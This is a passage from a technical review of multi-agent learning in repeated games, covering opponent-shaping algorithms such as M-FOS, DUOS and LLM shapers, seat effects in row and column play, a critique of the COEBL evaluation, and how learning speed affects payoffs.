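Against a naive learner, M-FOS first plays something like tit-for-tat until the learner cooperates, then alternates between an extortionate policy and defection. The naive learner's updates are too small to keep up with these changes, and it ends up scoring below the −2 it could guarantee by always defecting. M-FOS also won in matching pennies, by 0.20 a round against the naive learner and 0.19 against LOLA.

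The result against LOLA is less secure than it appears in the table. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with two methods, a genetic algorithm and PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and reported the better result for each opponent. The win over LOLA came from the genetic algorithm. With PPO, M-FOS earned −1.03 against LOLA and LOLA earned −1.02, which is close to full cooperation. The score of −0.51 against the naive learner came from PPO, while the genetic algorithm reached only about −0.75.

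M-FOS could also practise against LOLA over many training runs, while LOLA started each one afresh. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) cites a similar imbalance as the reason for not matching its own shaper, COALA-PG, against LOLA. COALA-PG would learn in detail how LOLA agents learn, but they couldn't observe its updates. When COALA-PG played M-FOS and both could practise, they ended up cooperating, with scores of 0.850 and 0.853.

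In Chicken, the advantage went to whoever committed first. Lu and colleagues set the payoff at 1 for winning, −1 for yielding and −100 for a crash. LOLA usually went straight after one update, and M-FOS learned to give way, earning −0.94 to LOLA's 0.87. When M-FOS could choose its opening policy instead of starting at random, it earned 0.5 and LOLA earned −1.5. Two LOLA players averaged −85.96, so they must have crashed in most rounds.

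The cooperative self-play score of −1.01 comes from a separate training scheme, in which M-FOS first trains against naive learners and then increasingly against copies of itself. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) notes that training against naive learners alone commonly produces an exploiter, while the self-play scheme produces reciprocity. The two scores therefore describe different agents.

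### What happens when shapers meet

Much of the evidence for shaping comes from matches against naive gradient learners, often after training against the same kind of opponent. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a tournament to test whether the results carry over to other opponents. Nine algorithms played the Prisoner's Dilemma, and every pair played 128 series of 50 matches, with 20 rounds per match. They included SHAPER, which combines M-FOS's two levels of learning in a single network with memory, and a version of LOLA that estimates its opponent's policy.

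Lee and colleagues also entered their own method, DUOS. It uses a neural network to decide how an agent should change its policy after each match, based only on the agent's own payoffs and the moves it has seen. They trained the network first on a mix of 40% self-play, 40% naive learners and 20% fixed opponents, then against opponents that had learned to exploit it.

The table shows some of the average payoffs, where mutual cooperation yields 3. The last column averages over all eight opponents, including those not shown, and excludes self-play.

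| | M-FOS | SHAPER | LOLA | DUOS | Naive | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **M-FOS** | – | 1.42 | 1.66 | 2.00 | 3.88 | 1.91 |
| **SHAPER** | 1.35 | – | 1.92 | 2.13 | 3.53 | 1.94 |
| **LOLA** | 1.53 | 1.77 | – | 2.76 | 2.90 | 1.96 |
| **DUOS** | 1.73 | 1.93 | 2.58 | 2.93 | 3.96 | 2.18 |
| **Naive** | 1.08 | 1.57 | 2.60 | 0.90 | – | 1.64 |

The objection is largely right about M-FOS and SHAPER. Both earned more than 3.5 a round against the naive learner, but less than 1.5 when they played each other. M-FOS had trained only against naive learners here, and its large win over LOLA shrank to M-FOS's 1.66 against LOLA's 1.53.

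DUOS earned less than its opponent in six of its eight pairings but still came first, because it lost narrowly in matches where both sides scored fairly well. In self-play, both copies cooperated in 93.4% of rounds. Against the naive learner, DUOS's cooperation ended at 16.4%, while the learner's rose to 92.9%. To check whether DUOS had caused this by changing its policy over time, Lee and colleagues replayed the series with DUOS's policy frozen after the first match. The naive learner then cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds.

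The naive learner gained from the shapers' aggression in Chicken. M-FOS and SHAPER scored nearly 4 points a round against it, the maximum possible, but crashed so often against each other that they scored 0.06 and 0.26 in those matches. The naive learner usually yielded, scored about 1 against each of them, and finished second of seven. DUOS, using the rule it had learned in the Prisoner's Dilemma, finished third.

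Training against exploiters cut DUOS's exploitability from 0.376 to 0.144 in matching pennies, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma it changed the tournament score by only 0.02, well within the statistical uncertainty.

Lee and colleagues designed DUOS and also ran the tournament, and the entrants didn't all have the same information. M-FOS, for instance, received its opponent's policy, while DUOS did not. Another shaper, Reciprocator, played 2,048 unscored practice matches before each update. Lee and colleagues checked each method against its published results where they could and excluded two that failed, including Advantage Alignment, which missed its target in all six attempts.

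### Language models as shapers

LOLA is impractical for large language models because the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of parameters. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, adapted the M-FOS approach instead. They trained pairs of copies of a small model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, to play repeated games. One copy updated after every 20-round episode, as a naive learner does. The other copy, the shaper, updated only after five episodes, and its prompt included a count of how often each outcome had occurred so far.

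| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

The shaper exploited its opponent in the first three games, but in the Stag Hunt it led the opponent to the better equilibrium. An ordinary learner that received a similar summary didn't become a shaper, so the extra information in the prompt did not explain the result.

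Garcia Segura and colleagues also varied the opponent's initial chance of cooperating from about 75% to about 25%, and the shaper's score in the Prisoner's Dilemma stayed between 3.95 and 3.99. But all these opponents were naive learners. The Prisoner's Dilemma opponent could have earned at least 1 a round by defecting, so its score of 0.10 partly reflects how poorly it learned.

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested a trained agent against a learner that tries to exploit it. They first found that ordinary reinforcement learning drove several open language models towards greedy play in three games. They then used a version of Advantage Alignment, which gives the action in round t the training weight

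A₁(t) + βγ · A₂(t) · Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k),

with the sum over all earlier rounds k. A₁ and A₂ are the advantages of the two players, meaning how much better each one did than expected. The factor γ discounts distant rounds, and β sets the strength of the shaping. If βγ is 0.5 and the sum is +2, an action that gives the other player an advantage of 1 gains 1 in weight. If recent rounds have gone badly and the sum is −2, the same action loses 1. The agent therefore learns to help a partner when things have gone well and to withhold help when they haven't.

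Training requires access to both players' rewards, but the trained agent sees only its own observations. Piche and colleagues froze this agent and let a naive learner train against it. The learner failed to exploit it and moved towards cooperation. The result is encouraging, although the six attempts to reproduce the original small-network version in the Prisoner's Dilemma failed.

### Adapting within a single match

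The methods above separate the learner that updates quickly from the shaper that updates slowly. Weis and colleagues removed this separation by using agents that adapt in context, meaning their network weights stay fixed during a match but their moves depend on everything that has happened in it. The agents were small recurrent neural networks, trained between matches with ordinary reinforcement learning.

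Weis and colleagues had each agent play half of its 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma matches against another learning agent and half against a fixed opponent, whose probability of cooperating after each outcome of the previous round was chosen at random. The agent had to infer from the moves which kind of opponent it faced. Over ten runs, agents in this mixed pool learned to cooperate with each other. They learned to defect when the researchers either removed the fixed opponents or told each agent whom it was playing.

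Weis and colleagues then tested their explanation in stages:

1. They trained an agent only against the varied fixed opponents. It learned to recognise an opponent's strategy during a match and switch to the best reply.
2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, by behaving in ways that made cooperation look like the best reply.
3. They trained two extorting agents against each other, and both became more cooperative.

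An agent that is told its opponent's identity doesn't need to adapt during the match, so another agent can't shape its play by influencing how it adapts. This would explain why both changes to the training led to defection.

The effect depends on the training algorithm. The third stage led to cooperation when agents were trained with Weis and colleagues' method, which learns to predict the course of a match and plans with those predictions. With A2C, a standard algorithm, the agents at first moved towards cooperation, but in some runs they later collapsed into mutual defection. The learning agents in every pool shared a training method, so the experiments don't show how they would fare against a learner of a different design.

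## When does it matter who is the row player and who is the column player?

Most of the games in the shaping experiments are symmetric, so neither algorithm could gain from being the row or column player. Many other games give one position higher payoffs than the other. In those games, a weaker algorithm can win a match because it had the better position, and the score of one match doesn't show whether this happened.

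### Splitting a lead into two parts

Suppose algorithms A and B play a game in which their payoffs add up to 1 in every round. They play one match with A as the row player and another with B as the row player. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Seating | A's average payoff | B's average payoff | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A row, B column | 0.60 | 0.40 | +0.20 |
| B row, A column | 0.45 | 0.55 | −0.10 |
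| Average | 0.525 | 0.475 | +0.05 |

A led by 0.20 in the first match, but the row player won both matches, averaging 0.575 against the column player's 0.425. That difference of 0.15 is the seat effect. A's average lead over both seatings, 0.05, is the algorithm edge. Three quarters of A's lead in the first match therefore came from playing as the row player.

If A leads by d₁ as the row player and by d₂ as the column player, then

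algorithm edge = (d₁ + d₂)/2 and seat effect = (d₁ − d₂)/2.

A leads by 0.20 when it plays the rows (its edge of 0.05 plus the seat effect of 0.15) and trails by 0.10 when it plays the columns (0.05 − 0.15).

### When the edge depends on the seat

The formulas assume that A's edge is the same in both seats. We can't test this assumption with only two results, because one edge and one seat effect will always fit them exactly. The test needs two more matches, in which each algorithm plays a copy of itself. In the second invented example below, each cell shows the row player's average payoff, and the column player gets the rest.

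| | Column player A | Column player B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player A** | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| **Row player B** | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A beats B by 0.20 as the row player and ties with B as the column player, so the formulas give an edge of 0.10 and a seat effect of 0.10. Neither number describes the game well. A and B are equally good as the column player, since row player A gets 0.60 against either of them and row player B gets 0.50. Being the row player is an advantage only for A, because two copies of B tie.

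The average is misleading for anyone who needs an algorithm for only one role. For example, a network defender never plays the intruder. If the defender is the column player in this game, it gains nothing by replacing B with A.

Comparing two algorithms in the same seat against the same opponent avoids the problem. Zawadzki and colleagues call this set-up a partially specified match. It fixes the game, one player and that player's seat, and leaves the other seat open. If two algorithms take the open seat in turn, any difference between their scores is due to the algorithms or to chance.

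Xu and colleagues ran comparisons of this type in randomly generated games. A multiplicative-weights player always held the first seat, and either a second copy of it or a learner with low swap regret held the other. With the same learning rates, the copy earned 0.1 more per round than the swap-regret learner in one game and 0.1 less in another. Each comparison is fair for the second seat but doesn't show which learner would do better in the first.

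### Where seat effects come from

The most obvious case is a game whose payoff table treats the two players differently. In the first Stackelberg example above, the only single-round equilibrium gives the row player 2 points and the column player 1. If two copies of the same algorithm settle there, the one in the row role scores 1 point more per round.

In a zero-sum game, the value measures the row player's advantage. Take a version of matching pennies in which the row player wins 2 for matching on heads, wins 1 for matching on tails, and loses 1 otherwise. By playing heads 40% of the time, the row player averages 0.2 per round against either action, and the column player can keep the row player's average to 0.2 by also playing heads 40% of the time. Two perfect players would therefore finish 400 points apart on average after 1,000 rounds. Nash regret corrects for this advantage by comparing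 each player's total with the value of the game for that player's role.

A value of zero doesn't guarantee equal seats, because mistakes may cost one player more than the other. Consider this invented zero-sum game, with the row player's payoffs:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0 | 3 |
| **Bottom** | −1 | 5 |

In equilibrium, the row player plays Top and the column player plays Left, and the value of the game is 0. But the row player loses only 1 by switching to Bottom, while the column player loses 3 by switching to Right. If two copies of Q-learning settle on the equilibrium and each keeps choosing an action at random in 10% of rounds, the row player averages about 0.11 per round.

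The number of actions matters too. In the random game of O'Donoghue and colleagues, the learner had ten actions and its opponent five, and the average payoff favoured the learner. K-learning averaged 0.421 against a best-response opponent. No learner can average more than the game's value against such an opponent, so the value was about 0.42 or more, and with perfect play on both sides the learner would have finished at least 0.84 a round ahead.

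When the players have different numbers of actions, one seat can also be harder to learn, and how much harder depends on the algorithm. Exp3's regret bound depends only on its own number of actions, so it is about 1.7 times as large in the ten-action seat as in the five-action seat. UCB's bound depends on the size of the whole table, so it is the same in both seats. Swapping the seats in this game could therefore change the gap between Exp3 and UCB as well as the seat effect.

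A seat may also come with better information or extra moves. *Formal specification and behavioral simulation of the holiday gift exchange game* (2026) simulates a party game in which 29 players take turns choosing gifts and can steal from each other. The player in seat 1 sees the entire game before making a final swap. In the basic version, when players valued the gifts similarly, seat 1 averaged the maximum value of 1.000 and seat 2 averaged 0.690. Seat 1 had the highest average in all 48 versions of the simulation.

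### How to check a table for symmetry

A game is symmetric if the players could swap seats without changing anything except the names of their actions. The simplest zero-sum case is a payoff table in which exchanging the rows and columns flips the sign of every entry (A = −Aᵀ), as in rock-paper-scissors. In a general-sum game, the column player's payoff table must be the row player's table with its rows and columns exchanged, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0 in either seat.

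Some games are symmetric only after their actions are renamed. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games*, count matching pennies as symmetric because swapping the names of one player's actions turns the player who wants to match into the player who wants to differ. They also count the Battle of the Sexes, where a couple wants to spend the evening together but one prefers the theatre and the other the pub. In that game, swapping the names of both players' actions gives the same game with the players' roles reversed.

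A game has this kind of symmetry if you can write out the table as the other player sees it and recover the original by reordering rows and columns. A 2×2 table has only four reorderings to try, and a 3×3 table has 36. A zero-sum table can't have this symmetry if some number appears more often than its negative. This rules out the unequal version of matching pennies above, which contains a 2 and no −2.

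In a symmetric game, the row and column players have the same number of actions, receive the same payoffs for the same choices and lose as much from the same mistake. If the game is also zero-sum, its value is zero. Who plays row and who plays column can still matter if the players know different things or if their programs handle the two roles differently.

### Seat effects that survive in symmetric games

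The 2×2 game on which Thompson sampling fails is symmetric after renaming when r is 1, but the choice of role still matters because the unknown cell affects the two players differently. As the column player, Thompson sampling makes a mistake that loses points in a quarter of rounds and never learns r. Suppose it is instead the row player, with the same uncertainty about r, against a column player who knows r and always plays column 1. It again starts by picking the worse row a quarter of the time, but its first mistake reveals the unknown cell. Ignoring noise, it loses 1 point, learns that r is 1 and makes no further mistakes.

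An algorithm's implementation can make it matter who is the row player and who is the column player, even when both know the same things. Poland and Hutter tested an algorithm called AIξ, which averages over many possible models of its opponent and plans up to eight rounds ahead. When two identical copies played matching pennies, the row player always won. Both copies made the same calculation and chose the same side of the coin, and the row player wins when the sides match. One way to keep the copies from always making the same choice is to give them different planning depths. In Chicken, a second copy that planned nine rounds ahead kept defecting while the other gave way.

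Randomised algorithms mostly avoid this problem if each copy has its own random seed, as in Zawadzki and colleagues' self-play matches. Their version of fictitious play starts with a count of one for each opposing action. It breaks ties by repeating its previous action or, if that action is no longer among the best, by choosing at random. A program that always chose the first tied action in its list could still have the problem.

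Choosing an equilibrium without favouring the row or column player is harder. AWESOME needs a target equilibrium that both copies know in advance, and Zawadzki and colleagues' version uses the first one their solver finds. In Poland and Hutter's Battle of the Sexes, the theatre equilibrium pays one player 2 and the other 4, and the pub equilibrium reverses the payoffs. If the solver always returned the same one, two copies of AWESOME would settle on it, and one seat would earn twice as much as the other even though the game is symmetric.

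In zero-sum games, researchers often write separate code for the player who maximizes the payoff and the player who minimizes it. For the minimizing player, UCB must subtract its exploration bonus rather than add it, because optimism then means expecting low payoffs. If a programmer forgot to change the sign, the minimizing player would run a pessimistic algorithm still labeled UCB.

Starting values need similar care. O'Donoghue and colleagues' version of UCB assumes payoffs between 0 and 1 and sets the average for an unvisited cell to 0. Before any bonus is added, that estimate is the worst possible payoff for the player who wants high numbers and the best possible payoff for the player who wants low ones.

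When Zawadzki and colleagues compared their version of AWESOME with the original program in ten games, their version earned more in three of them. They checked their code at length against the published description but never found the cause.

### How studies have assigned seats

One solution is to play every pairing in both orders, so that each algorithm plays as both row and column player. Zawadzki and colleagues did this because many of their games were asymmetric. With 11 algorithms and 600 games, they ran 11 × 11 × 600 = 72,600 matches, and each algorithm's average covered 6,600 scores from each role. Ignoring player order would have reduced the total to 39,600 matches. The experiment took about a third of a year of computing time, and the extra matches accounted for a substantial part of it.

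Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2012), in *Comparative Evaluation of Multiagent Learning Algorithms*, likewise repeated every match for every possible order of the players because performance may depend on position. Each pair of their five algorithms played 50 matches of 100,000 rounds in each two-player game, 25 in each order.

Their choice of games made the sweeps necessary. They used all 78 structurally distinct 2×2 games in which each player ranks the four outcomes without ties, counting a game and its mirror image as one. Counting mirror images separately would give 144 games, because 66 of the 78 are asymmetric and 12 are symmetric. Each asymmetric game appeared in the list in only one orientation, and the sweeps covered the other.

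Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's procedure for three-player games names the tested algorithm as player 1, but the algorithm probably played in every seat, because they describe sweeps as a rule for all their experiments. With three players, a sweep has six orders. They also generated the 500 three-player games at random, without favouring any position. Even without sweeps, seat effects would therefore tend to cancel out across the games, although they would add noise to the result of each one.

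Other researchers avoid the issue by using symmetric games. Poland and Hutter used only symmetric games, five in all. O'Donoghue and colleagues ran their head-to-head matches only in rock-paper-scissors and called the comparison fair because neither player has an advantage. Using only symmetric games halves the number of matches, but it excludes most games, including about 85% of the 78 above.

Keeping the learner in one seat is reasonable when the task has only one seat for a learner. In their random game with ten actions, O'Donoghue and colleagues always put the learner in the ten-action seat. They were testing how well an algorithm copes with conditions chosen by nature or an informed opponent, and swapping seats with nature would make no sense. All six algorithms played from the same seat against the same type of opponent, so the ranking is fair for that seat.

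### The case of COEBL

*Randomised Optimism via Competitive Co-Evolution for Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (Lin, 2025) relied on symmetric games to compare a new algorithm, COEBL, with three older ones. COEBL is a randomised algorithm similar to UCB. It keeps the average payoff of each cell and adds a random amount to each average in every round. The random amounts are centred on a bonus like UCB's, and both the bonus and the spread shrink as the cell gets more visits. Most of COEBL's draws are too high, unlike Thompson sampling's, which are as likely to be too low as too high.

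COEBL then computes an equilibrium strategy for the altered table. It switches to this new strategy only if the new strategy has a strictly better worst case on that table than the one it used in the previous round. The name is short for Competitive Co-evolutionary Bandit Learning and comes from an analogy with evolution, in which the random changes act as mutations and the comparison acts as selection.

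Lin proves that COEBL's Nash regret against any opponent grows no faster than UCB's, apart from constant factors. In a game with m actions per player and payoffs between 0 and 1, it is at most 2√(2cTm² ln(2T²m²)) over T rounds, where c controls the size of the bonus and must be at least 8. For three actions and 3,000 rounds, as in the longest matches in the experiments, this limit is about 5,700 points. A player could lose at most 3,000 points in such a match, so the theorem provides no useful limit there, and the case for COEBL over UCB rests on the experiments.

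The opponents were UCB, Exp3 and Exp3-IX, a later variant of Exp3. Besides rock-paper-scissors, Lin used two games in which each player picks a string of zeros and ones. In DIAGONAL, the player with more ones wins a point from the other. In BIGGERNUMBER, the player whose string is the larger binary number wins. The strings had two to seven digits, so each player had between 4 and 128 actions. The string of all ones never loses in either game, and both players choose it in equilibrium.

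The opponent was always the row player and tried to maximize the payoff, while COEBL was the column player and tried to minimize it. Lin reports the row player's regret averaged over 50 runs. The value of each game is 0, so positive regret is the number of points COEBL won.

| Game | Row player's regret against COEBL |
|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors (UCB only) | between 5 and 10 after round 2,000 |
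| DIAGONAL | 16.2 to 389.8 |
| BIGGERNUMBER | 8.39 to 351.27 |

The largest DIAGONAL result, with six-digit strings, amounts to about 0.13 points a round over 3,000 rounds. The table for six-digit strings has 4,096 cells, more than the number of rounds, so the players could not have visited all of them.

The lead over UCB in rock-paper-scissors is much less certain. Lin defines regret using the payoffs a player receives, which include random noise. If the plots follow that definition, chance alone would typically put the row player's regret 8 to 10 points above or below zero when two equally good players meet, even averaged over 50 runs.

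COEBL's big wins over UCB may be due as much to its larger bonus as to the randomness that Lin credits. In rock-paper-scissors, Lin set c to 2, which makes COEBL's bonus nearly the same as UCB's once a cell has several visits. The big wins came in the other two games, where Lin set c to 8, which makes the bonus about twice as large.

### What symmetry excuses in the COEBL matches

COEBL was the column player in all 39 pairings (three opponents across 13 versions of the games), and neither the main text nor the appendix describes a match with the roles swapped. In the appendix, Lin defends this design by pointing out that every payoff matrix satisfies A = −Aᵀ, so neither the row player nor the column player has an advantage.

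The argument is correct about the games. All the tables pass the symmetry test, and in each match both players started without knowing the payoffs and saw the same moves, so none of COEBL's 389.8 points came from an advantage in the rules.

The argument doesn't cover the programs. Earlier researchers had not released their code, so Lin reimplemented all the algorithms. The paper describes COEBL only for the row player and calls the column player's version symmetric. In every head-to-head match, the older algorithm was the row player, who maximizes the payoff, and COEBL was the column player, who minimizes it. A bug that weakened the older algorithms as row players would look the same in the results as a real advantage for COEBL.

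The paper's notation could easily lead to such a fault. In O'Donoghue and colleagues' setup, the column player seeks high numbers, while in Lin's, the row player does. But Lin's formula for the best strategy still assigns the high-number player's probabilities to the columns. In rock-paper-scissors this would make no difference, because the equilibrium is the same either way. In DIAGONAL, a program that followed the formula literally would choose the string of all zeros, which never wins.

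The results suggest that the actual code doesn't make this mistake. In self-play, the two copies of COEBL approached the correct equilibrium with strings of two and three digits. UCB and COEBL also came close to it in their DIAGONAL match with four digits, which would be surprising if UCB's row version were faulty. There is no such evidence for the larger games, because no pairing came close to equilibrium in them.

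Lin's self-play matches could have provided a direct check. Two copies of UCB in a symmetric game should do about equally well on average, so a consistent lead for the column player would point to a fault in the code. But Lin reports self-play as absolute regret, which doesn't show who won. Plotting the ordinary regret of the same matches would show this without new runs. Swapping the seats in all 39 pairings would take as much compute as the original head-to-head matches, but would also show whether COEBL keeps its advantage as the row player.

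Even swapping seats wouldn't show how COEBL does in asymmetric games. Lin's theorem covers any square table with payoffs between 0 and 1, but all three test games have a value of 0, and two of them reward finding the one string that never loses. In a random table like the one O'Donoghue and colleagues used, the row and column seats could differ in value and difficulty, so an evaluator would have to run COEBL in both to separate its edge from the advantage of its position.

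## Why can two learners get unequal payoffs in a symmetric game?

Neither player's position has an advantage in a symmetric game, but two different learners can still get very different payoffs, often because one changes its play faster than the other. The order in which they update also affects their payoffs.

### A contest between two equilibria

Xu and colleagues matched multiplicative weights against a learner with low swap regret in this version of the Battle of the Sexes, with the row player's payoff first:

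| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 0.1 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 0.1, 1 |

Both players want to choose the same action, but the row player prefers A and the column player prefers B. Like the version in the previous section, the game is symmetric once the actions are renamed. Each match lasted 1,000 rounds. The table shows the average payoffs per round, with the row player's first. One set of results covers 100 matches in which both algorithms used the same step size, and the other covers 1,000 matches with a corrected step size, explained below.

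| Row player | Column player | Same step size | Corrected step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights | Swap-regret learner | 0.70, 0.36 | 0.53, 0.55 |
| Swap-regret learner | Multiplicative weights | 0.36, 0.70 | 0.55, 0.53 |
| Multiplicative weights | Multiplicative weights | 0.49, 0.58 | 0.54, 0.54 |
| Swap-regret learner | Swap-regret learner | 0.48, 0.58 | 0.56, 0.52 |

When both used the same step size, multiplicative weights earned about twice as much as the swap-regret learner. Switching their positions also switches their scores, so the advantage comes from the algorithm, not the position.

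In every pairing the paper reports, each learner's score is the same to two decimal places in either seat. Two separate sets of 100 matches in this game would agree that closely only about one time in fifteen, so Xu and colleagues may have run each pairing in one seating and copied the scores to the other. The game's symmetry justifies this, but it would hide a fault in the code for one seat.

### Is the column player's lead real?

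In self-play with the same step size, the column player scored 0.58 and the row player 0.49. Although the game is symmetric, this looks like a seat effect like the one the previous section separated from the algorithm edge.

Chance explains the unequal payoffs. Each match soon settles on A or on B and stays there, so one player averages close to 1 and the other close to 0.1. The gap is about +0.9 or −0.9 in every match, with a standard deviation of 0.9 if both outcomes are equally likely. Over 100 matches, the standard error of the average gap is 0.9/√100 = 0.09, which is also the size of the observed gap. A gap that size means about 45 of the 100 matches settled on A, and 100 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time.

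Long matches add little evidence, because nearly all 1,000 rounds of a match repeat the outcome of its opening. Treating the 100,000 rounds as independent would give a standard error of 0.003, which would make the column player's lead look certain when it isn't.

The gap of 0.34 between the two different algorithms is about four standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance. In the larger experiment, the standard error was 0.03 and the column player's lead in self-play disappeared. An evaluator would need about 1,300 matches for a true gap of 0.05 to equal two standard errors.

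### Why the swap-regret learner is slower

Xu and colleagues used Blum and Mansour's method to build their swap-regret learner from N copies of multiplicative weights, one for each action. Each copy recommends probabilities for the actions, and the learner combines these recommendations into one mixture. It then divides each round's losses among the copies in proportion to how likely it was to play each copy's action. All actions are equally likely at the start, so each copy receives only 1/N of the losses, and the learner adapts about N times more slowly than a single copy receiving all the losses.

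If the column player opens with A, the row player's loss is 0 for A and 1 for B. With a step size ε of 0.5, multiplicative weights multiplies each action's weight by 0.5 to the power of its loss, so B's weight falls to 0.5 and the algorithm plays A with probability 67%. Each copy of multiplicative weights inside the swap-regret learner receives half the loss, so B's weight falls only to 0.71 and the learner plays A with probability 59%.

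The correction raises the copies' step size to 1 − (1 − ε)^K, where K is the number of actions. Each copy then multiplies its weights by (1 − ε)^(K × the loss it receives), and the factor of K cancels the division by K. For ε = 0.5 and two actions, the corrected step size is 0.75. With this step size, multiplicative weights scored 0.53 and the swap-regret learner scored 0.55, a gap smaller than the standard error.

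### Where the correction fails

The correction worked less well in auctions, where two bidders compete for an item worth 1 to each of them. Bids go up in steps of 0.05, and Xu and colleagues set K to 20. In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, and in a second-price auction it pays the other bidder's bid. The table gives the payoffs when both algorithms used a step size of 0.5, and when multiplicative weights used 0.1 and the swap-regret learner used the matching corrected value of 0.88.

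| | First-price, same | First-price, corrected | Second-price, same | Second-price, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Multiplicative weights against swap-regret learner** | 0.11, 0.11 | 0.09, 0.12 | 0.41, 0.01 | 0.03, 0.16 |
| **Two multiplicative-weights players** | 0.07 each | 0.12 each | 0.02 each | 0.08 each |
| **Two swap-regret learners** | 0.14 each | 0.08 each | 0.10 each | 0.04 each |

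In a second-price auction, bidding 1 is never worse than any other bid, because a bidder's own bid doesn't set the price it pays. Once one player has learned to bid 1, the other can't make a profit. With the same step size, multiplicative weights learned to bid 1 first and earned 0.41 to the swap-regret learner's 0.01. After the correction, the swap-regret learner learned it first and earned 0.16 to 0.03.

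The correction probably overshoots because it is only accurate when the learner divides its losses evenly. As the learner concentrates on one bid, that bid's copy receives nearly all of the loss, and the correction still multiplies that loss by 20. With two actions, the correction is too large by at most a factor of two.

Xu and colleagues found the two random games in the previous section, one favouring each algorithm by 0.1 a round, by searching for payoff tables in which the choice of algorithm mattered even after the correction. In tables from 2×2 to 5×5, switching the column player's algorithm never changed that player's payoff by more than 0.1 a round. Only a few 7×7 tables showed a consistent difference.

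According to the paper's abstract, unfair learning rates can't explain these differences. The claim is more cautious in the discussion section, with good reason, because the same correction might make a learner too fast in one table and too slow in another. The results do rule out a single ranking of the two algorithms across games.

### When speed helps and when slowness does

In the Battle of the Sexes, the slower learner did worse because of where the learners started. Game theorists usually expect a slow learner to gain, since a player who can't change its strategy quickly is in effect committed, and commitment lets a player reach its Stackelberg value.

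If the column player chooses A with probability y, the row player earns y from A and 0.1 × (1 − y) from B, so A is better whenever y is above 1/11. Both learners start by choosing at random, so y is 1/2, and each does best by moving towards its favourite action. The first to play its favourite more than 10/11 of the time gets the larger payoff, because the other player then earns more by playing that action too.

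When average payoffs replace random moves, a learner with a step size of 0.5 plays its favourite move 91% of the time after ten rounds, while one that learns half as fast plays its favourite only 66% of the time. The slower learner then plays its favourite less often, falling below half the time after about 35 rounds and to about 10% after 100. In the real matches the moves are random, so the slower learner sometimes gets lucky early, and it won roughly three matches in ten.

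If both learners start by playing their favourites 95% of the time, each earns more by giving way, and the faster learner does so first. After about 25 rounds it gives way often enough that the slower learner's best reply is its own favourite again, and the match settles on that favourite. Xu and colleagues likewise note that their result depends on the random start.

Biologists faced the same problem in explaining how two species that help each other divide the benefits. Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003), in *The Red King Effect*, argued that slow evolution "effectively ties the hands of a species", letting it bargain better. The name plays on the Red Queen hypothesis that a species must evolve quickly to keep up with the species around it.

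In *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games*, Gokhale and Traulsen (2013) showed that either the faster or the slower species can end up earning more. In their game, members of each species are generous or selfish. Two generous partners earn 1.5 each, a selfish one earns 2 from a generous partner who gets 1, and two selfish ones earn nothing. Being selfish therefore earns more only if over 2/3 of the other species is generous. If both species start below that level, both become more generous, but the faster one passes 2/3 first, so the slower one ends up selfish and earns more. If both start above it, the faster species becomes selfish first and earns more.

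Gokhale and Traulsen had one species evolve at an eighth of the other's speed. In groups of two, the threshold was 0.67 and most starting points favoured the slower species. In groups of twenty, the threshold was 0.06 and most starting points favoured the faster one. *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects in mutualisms* (Gao, Li and Wang, 2015) puts the dividing line at a threshold of one half, if the game is symmetric and every starting point is equally likely. The threshold in the Battle of the Sexes is 1/11, far below one half, so speed should usually help there, and it did.

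Learning speed makes little difference when one action is best whatever the other player does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players earned 0.11 in every pairing of the two algorithms. In the first-price auction, slower learning helped both players, because profits vanish as the bids approach 1 and slower learners take longer to bid that high. With the same step size, switching from multiplicative weights to the swap-regret learner raised a bidder's payoff from 0.07 to 0.11 against multiplicative weights and from 0.11 to 0.14 against the swap-regret learner. This is an exception to the paper's general finding that the swap-regret learner is the worse choice.

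### Leading by updating rarely

In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) studied how a large difference in speed decides which player leads. The players are a decision-maker, such as a bank or an email provider, and the people who adapt to its rules. Most earlier work assumed that the decision-maker leads by announcing a rule and people then respond.

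Suppose a spam filter retrains every couple of hours and spammers change their emails once a week. By the time the spammers count the clicks on their new emails, the filter has already adjusted. What they earn depends on how the filter responds, so the spammers lead and the filter follows. Some ride-sharing drivers have led a pricing algorithm in the same way. They logged off together, waited for the algorithm to raise fares in response to the shortage, and then logged back on.

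In a zero-sum game, following is never worse than leading, since the follower can respond to the leader's choice. If the game is given by a payoff table and players can use mixed strategies, leading and following are equally good by von Neumann's theorem. In games that are not zero-sum, both players can prefer the same order of play. Zrnic and colleagues give an example where a regression model predicts an outcome from people's characteristics, and people can shift those characteristics by up to 2 units to raise their predicted score.

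If the best weight on the unmanipulated data is 1, a shift of m lowers it to 1/(1 + m²), and people gain m/(1 + m²). When the model leads, people take its weight as given and shift by the full 2 units, which gains them 0.4. When people lead, they anticipate the model's response, shift by only 1 unit and gain 0.5. The model also benefits, because its error from manipulation falls from 0.4 to 0.25.

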